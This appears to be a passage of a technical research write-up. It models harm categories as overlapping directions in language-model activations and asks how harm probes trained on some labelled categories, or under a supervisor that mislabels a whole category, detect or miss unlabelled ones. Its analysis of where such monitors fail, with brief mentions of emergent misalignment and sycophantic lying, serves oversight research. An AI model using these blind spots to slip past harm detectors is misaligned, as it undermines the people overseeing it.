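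Suppose someone has correct labels for k categories and averages their directions. The shared part is the same in each, so it survives in full. The own parts point in k different directions, so averaging reduces their combined squared length from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k. The average then has a length of √(r + (1 − r)/k), which gives

cosine with an unlabelled category = r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

cosine with a labelled category = √(r + (1 − r)/k)

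The table shows the cosine with an unlabelled category. The limit is the value it approaches as k grows.

| Cosine between categories (r) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Limit | Categories needed to come within 5% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 22 |
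| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 84 |

If r is 1, harm is a single concept and one category is enough. Otherwise, each added category helps with the unlabelled ones, because averaging the directions shrinks the parts specific to each category. At r = 0.6, these parts make up 40 per cent of the averaged direction's squared length with one labelled category, 12 per cent with five and 6 per cent with ten. More prompts about fraud would give a more accurate fraud direction, but 40 per cent of its squared length would still be specific to fraud.

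The limit is √r because labels for other categories contain no information about the missing category's own part. In the earlier example, harmful and harmless prompts were 4 standard deviations apart along their category's own direction. With the same separation, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and r = 0.6, a direction from one labelled category detects 77 per cent of requests in an unlabelled category. A direction from five labelled categories detects 90 per cent, and adding more cannot raise this above 93 per cent. At r = 0.1, one category gives 11 per cent, five give 19 per cent, and the limit is 35 per cent.

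Averaging also makes the direction worse for the labelled categories. With five labelled categories, the averaged direction has a cosine of 0.82 with each category's direction at r = 0.6, but only 0.53 at r = 0.1. Adjusting for the covariance, as a probe does, would leave the averaged direction unchanged here, because the differences between the labelled categories are perpendicular to their average.

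### One direction or several detectors

When categories overlap little, "harmful" means something like "fraud or hate or malware", and a single direction represents that "or" poorly. A fraud request scores highly on the fraud part of a direction averaged across categories, but that part is only a small share of the total score. The alternative is to use a separate detector for each category and flag a request if any detector flags it.

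This rule causes extra false alarms. Ten independent detectors that each flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts would together flag 40 per cent. To keep the combined rate at 5 per cent, each can flag only about 0.5 per cent, so each needs a stricter threshold and misses more harm. The next table compares the two approaches when ten of 11 categories have correct labels. It uses the same separation of 4 standard deviations and a combined false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

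| Cosine between categories | Detector | Detection in labelled categories | Detection in the missing category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | one averaged direction | 94% | 91% |
| 0.6 | any of ten detectors | 96% | 87% |
| 0.1 | one averaged direction | 54% | 23% |
| 0.1 | any of ten detectors | 93% | 14% |

Separate detectors help little at r = 0.6. At r = 0.1, they do far better on the labelled categories but worse on the missing one, because none of them isolates the part that all the categories share. Good results on the labelled categories could therefore hide a worse failure on the missing one.

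Separate detectors also need more labels, and more detailed ones. Each detector learns only from harmful prompts in its own category, so 100 prompts per detector means 1,000 in total, and the labels must record each prompt's category. A weak supervisor that marks prompts only as harmful or harmless doesn't provide those categories. A nonlinear classifier or a fine-tuned model could in principle learn from such labels to detect harm in any of the categories, but it would still need examples from every one.

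Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes with an "any" rule, which flags a prompt if at least one probe flags it. If the probes were independent and each flagged 5 per cent of harmless prompts, the combination would flag 94 per cent. The real probes had very similar directions, so their false alarms would mostly coincide, but for the same reason the extra probes would add little.

### Random errors and whole-category errors

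The discussion so far has assumed that the available labels are correct. As before, random errors only shorten the difference-in-means vector. Randomly flipping 15 per cent of the labels in a balanced set reduces the vector to 70 per cent of its original length. The sampling noise stays about the same, so making up for the errors takes roughly twice as many examples.

Errors that cover a whole category do change the direction. Suppose the supervisor labels fraud correctly but labels all hate requests harmless, and hate requests make up 30 per cent of the prompts labelled harmless. The difference-in-means is then the fraud direction minus 0.3 times the hate direction. At r = 0.6, its projection on the hate direction is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, compared with 0.6 if the data contained no hate requests.

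In general, the projection on the missed category is r − q, where q is that category's share of the "harmless" class. Three cases with q = 0.3 show how much depends on r:

- At r = 1, the difference-in-means shrinks to 0.7 of its length but keeps its direction, just as with random errors.
- At r = 0.6, its cosine with the hate direction falls from 0.60 to 0.35. Correct labels for five categories instead of one raise this to 0.47, still well below the 0.73 they would give if hate were simply missing.
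- At r = 0.1, the projection is −0.2, so hate requests score lower on average than harmless ones.

Whole-category errors are therefore a problem only for traits made up of several concepts. A single capability can still suffer from other systematic errors.

Discarding suspect labels is a partial remedy. *Trust Functions*, a 2026 paper on choosing which weak labels to train on, uses the weak teacher's internal representations to estimate when its labels are reliable. If such a filter removed all the mislabelled hate requests, the projection would rise from 0.3 back to 0.6. But learning the part of the representation specific to hate would still require correct labels for hate requests.

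Many models of label errors use a fixed flip rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes several alternatives, including labelling sources of differing reliability and an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt. The errors of a supervisor with a blind spot for hate are closer to these cases than to random flips, even if the supervisor isn't malicious.

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters when the number of errors stays the same. They flipped enough correct labels to match a weak model's accuracy. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster than those of a real weak model. In another test, they added random noise to labels that already contained errors the student could reproduce.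 The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise, so it learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

They also made imitation as easy as possible by adding the weak label to each prompt as the writer's opinion. The student then recovered almost none of the gap to its ceiling, with an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The confidence method helped little, reaching 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Applying a rule such as "hate is harmless" is harder than copying an opinion written in the prompt, but perhaps not much harder. Probes can identify a request's harm category quite accurately, so a strong model probably has the information it needs to copy the rule.

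Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more general account of which errors a student copies. They treat fine-tuning as learning a linear function of fixed representations. In their theory, the errors that hurt the student's performance come from what its main representations cover but the weak model's don't. Errors that the student's main representations can't express don't carry over to new examples, even if the student fits them perfectly in training. A measure based on this difference in coverage, which needs no task labels, correlated strongly with student performance in tests with 150 small transformers and 52 language models.

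None of those tests concerned harm categories, but the theory implies that a strong model with a clear direction for hate could use it either to learn that hate is harmful or to copy a supervisor that treats all hate as harmless. Finer distinctions between harms would make both easier.

### When a student corrects its teacher

A student can still correct some systematic errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can improve on its labels. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the examples they cover. In *coverage expansion*, it also does well on examples the weak supervisor did not label.

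The explanation relies on neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose a supervisor labels one version of a fraud request correctly and a paraphrase of it wrongly. A student that answers the first correctly and treats paraphrases alike will also answer the second correctly, despite its wrong label. To fit the wrong label, the student would have to get the first version wrong or treat the two versions differently.

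This works in general only if mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call this condition *expansion* and measure it with a number c. For any large enough group of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, the share of mislabelled examples that neighbour the group must exceed c times the group's share of the correctly labelled examples. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled examples must neighbour more than 40 per cent of the mislabelled ones.

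If the student gives the same answer to every example and its neighbours, the bound simplifies to

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. Suppose α is 20 per cent and the student disagrees with 20 per cent of the labels. Without expansion, all we know is that its error is at most 40 per cent. With c = 0.8, its error is at most 16 per cent, so it must be more accurate than its teacher. The full version also allows for students that treat most, but not all, neighbours alike.

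The researchers tested the theory on film reviews. Their weak supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contained "horrible" more often. It gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on the activations of a pretrained text model. The table shows the student's worst results from five training runs.

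| Reviews | Measured expansion (c) | Weak labels that were wrong | Student's error where labels existed | Student's error where there were no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected its teacher on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but not on positive ones. The theory's upper limits of 5 and 37 per cent fit this difference. Without any labels, the student still did much better than guessing on both kinds of review. The result shows that correction can succeed for one class and fail for another, although the evidence comes from one small task and the researchers could only estimate expansion with a heuristic.

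The rule's mistakes depended on single words such as "horrible", which a paraphrase can easily remove. A supervisor that labels all hate requests harmless makes mistakes that depend on the subject of the request. A paraphrase of a hate request is still a hate request, so all the request's neighbours have the wrong label too.

We can apply the theory to this case in two ways, and neither gives a useful guarantee. If we treat hate as a separate part of the data, all its labels are wrong, but the theory requires fewer than half to be wrong in each part. If we group hate with ten other categories of equal size, only 9 per cent of the labels are wrong, but no correctly labelled request neighbours a mislabelled one, so c is zero. The same problem arises if the supervisor leaves hate unlabelled. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a student to succeed on hate, though it doesn't prove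 that the student must fail.

Lang and colleagues also allow neighbours to be defined as examples with similar internal representations, which could link the categories. In the small model, the average hate request is √(2 − 2r) away from the average fraud request and 1 away from the average harmless one. It is therefore closer to fraud, the known harm, only when r is above 0.5. Its distance from fraud is 0.89 at r = 0.6 and 1.34 at r = 0.1.

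Real requests also differ in subject, which the small model leaves out. A neighbourhood wide enough to include both hate and fraud might also include harmless questions about religion, and a student that gave the same answer throughout it would get some requests wrong. Wider neighbourhoods therefore make expansion easier to satisfy but make it harder for an accurate student to give neighbours the same answer.

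The student might also contribute knowledge of its own. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in a simple nonlinear model, a student can learn easy features from its teacher while using its pretraining to learn harder ones that the teacher can't capture. If the supervisor understands only fraud, hate might be one of those harder features. The result is less encouraging if the supervisor labels hate as harmless, because the student then has to learn the right answer despite labels that contradict it.

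### Rare categories in the student's data

A supervisor may have seen a category rarely rather than not at all. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a similar problem with a majority and a minority group in the data. They varied the minority's share separately in the teacher's training data and in the examples the teacher labelled for the student.

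Their theory predicts that a student trained on enough examples always beats its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's data and the student's. If the shares differ, the student can fail even with unlimited data. For example, it may fail if the minority makes up 40 per cent of the teacher's data but 10 per cent of the student's, and the groups are far enough apart.

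Experiments on four image datasets mostly supported the theory. In the original data, the minority made up at most 5 per cent of the examples. When a teacher was trained on such data, its student outperformed it if the student's data had the same imbalance, but the advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced. If harm behaves similarly, adding many hate prompts to the student's data could backfire when the teacher has seen few of them. The same risk appears in the small model, because extra hate prompts with the wrong label raise q and lower r − q.

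Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data were imbalanced, this selection left out more of the minority examples, yet accuracy in the worst group also rose on average. Leaving out examples of a harm category may do more damage. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the same features determine the right answer in both groups, but a harm category can have features of its own that the student never learns if its examples are left out.

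### Theory of task diversity

Research on transfer learning offers another way to ask which categories the labels need to cover. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider several training tasks that use the same underlying features but combine them differently. A learner first estimates the features from those tasks, then learns a new task from a small number of examples. Leaving out constants and minor terms, their bound on the extra error in the new task is

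(1/ν) × √((C_features + t × C_task)/(n × t)) + √(C_task/m)

where t is the number of training tasks, n the number of examples in each and m the number of examples of the new task. C_features and C_task measure how complex the features and the task-specific functions are. The number ν measures *task diversity*, meaning how well the training tasks cover the features that a new task might need.

If no training task uses a feature, nothing in training distinguishes the right version of that feature from a wrong one, so transfer can't help a new task that depends on it. When tasks combine features linearly, the training tasks must span the whole feature space. More examples from the same tasks don't fill a gap in that coverage. In an earlier general bound, more examples per task did not reduce the part of the error that comes from learning the features. Tripuraneni and colleagues removed that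 limitation, but only by assuming that the tasks are diverse.

In the small model, the part specific to an unlabelled category lies outside the span of the labelled categories, so the diversity condition fails whenever r is below 1. The shared part still transfers, so the cosine with an unlabelled category is above zero. Unlike the theory, which describes what the learner can guarantee for any new task, the small model describes how one particular direction performs.

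Overlap between the labelled categories makes a missing category easier to detect but reduces diversity. With five labelled categories, the least-covered direction in their span has 18 per cent of the total squared length at r = 0.1, but only 8 per cent at r = 0.6. Very similar categories provide little information about other features. This matters most when a model has to learn the features from scratch, and less for a pretrained language model, which already has features for many harms.

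The theory also assumes that the new task comes with some labelled examples. For logistic regression, the last term of the bound depends on the number of shared features, whereas the bound for learning the task alone depends on the number of values in the whole activation. With 12 shared features and 4,096 values per activation, the ratio is about 340. The bounds ignore constants, so this isn't an estimate of how many labels would be saved. But it suggests that a few correct examples from a missing category could help more than many from the categories already covered.

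Harm categories also break the assumption that every task draws its inputs from the same source, because each category's labels come with prompts about that category, such as fraud or hate. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) allows the inputs to differ, and finds that diversity then depends on both the task directions and how well the training tasks cover the new inputs. A supervisor could represent harm correctly and still provide poor coverage because its examples come from too narrow a range of subjects.

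### How the model compares with reported results

The small model correctly predicts that averaging helps. Refusal directions from mixed sources worked better than most directions from a single source, and truth probes trained on many datasets transferred better than those trained on one. The model also predicts that a pooled harm direction should work worse on hate than hate's own direction but better than another category's direction. Zhao and colleagues found this order when they compared the hate, pooled and political campaigning directions.

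But the direction for adult content worked as well on hate requests as the direction for hate did, so not all pairs overlap equally. The performance of Islam and Surdeanu's text classifier was similarly uneven, falling far more on copyright than on the other topics they left out of its training.

An invented example shows how much unequal overlap matters. Suppose hate has a cosine of 0.9 with adult content and 0.3 with each of nine other categories. Adult content also has a cosine of 0.3 with each of those nine, and the nine have cosines of 0.6 with each other. The table shows how well different sets of labels align with hate.

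| Labelled categories | Cosine with hate |
|---|---|
| Adult content only | 0.90 |
| The nine others | 0.37 |
| All ten | 0.47 |

One closely related category works better than all ten together, because averaging dilutes the part that hate shares with adult content. Separate detectors would preserve that part but would cause more false alarms. The number of labelled categories is therefore a poor measure of coverage unless we also know how close each missing category is to the labelled ones.

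Even the typical overlap between harm categories is uncertain. Shah and colleagues' low-rank result would require cosines of about 0.95, at which labels for one category would already align well with the rest. At 0.6, labels for several categories are needed. The model therefore can't yet reliably predict how many categories the labels must cover in any real system.

The model also uses a fixed r, but r can change between layers. One explanation for Park and colleagues' result was that later layers compute general harm from the category residuals. Suppose a layer adds half the length of each category's own part to the shared part. At r = 0.6, the shared part grows from 0.77 to 1.09 while the own part stays at 0.63, so the cosine between categories rises to 0.75. Labels for a few categories might then be enough at a late layer but not at an earlier one. This would not help with a category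 that later layers fail to connect to general harm.

Finally, the model assumes that training leaves the activations unchanged. This may be a reasonable first approximation, because Burns and colleagues saw much the same trends when they froze both models and trained only linear classifiers as when they fine-tuned, though fine-tuning gave better results. But their tasks were not divided into harm categories, and emergent misalignment suggests that narrow fine-tuning can have effects well beyond its training data.

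If fine-tuning doubled the length of the part that category directions share, a cosine of 0.6 between two categories would rise to 0.86, and labels for one would generalize much better to the other. A cosine of 0.1 would rise only to 0.31. Training could also make the directions for different concepts less similar, as chat training seems to have done with factual truth and sycophantic lying in Llama models. A supervisor that consistently labels hate differently from other harms might have the same effect, because its labels would reward the model for separating hate from the rest.
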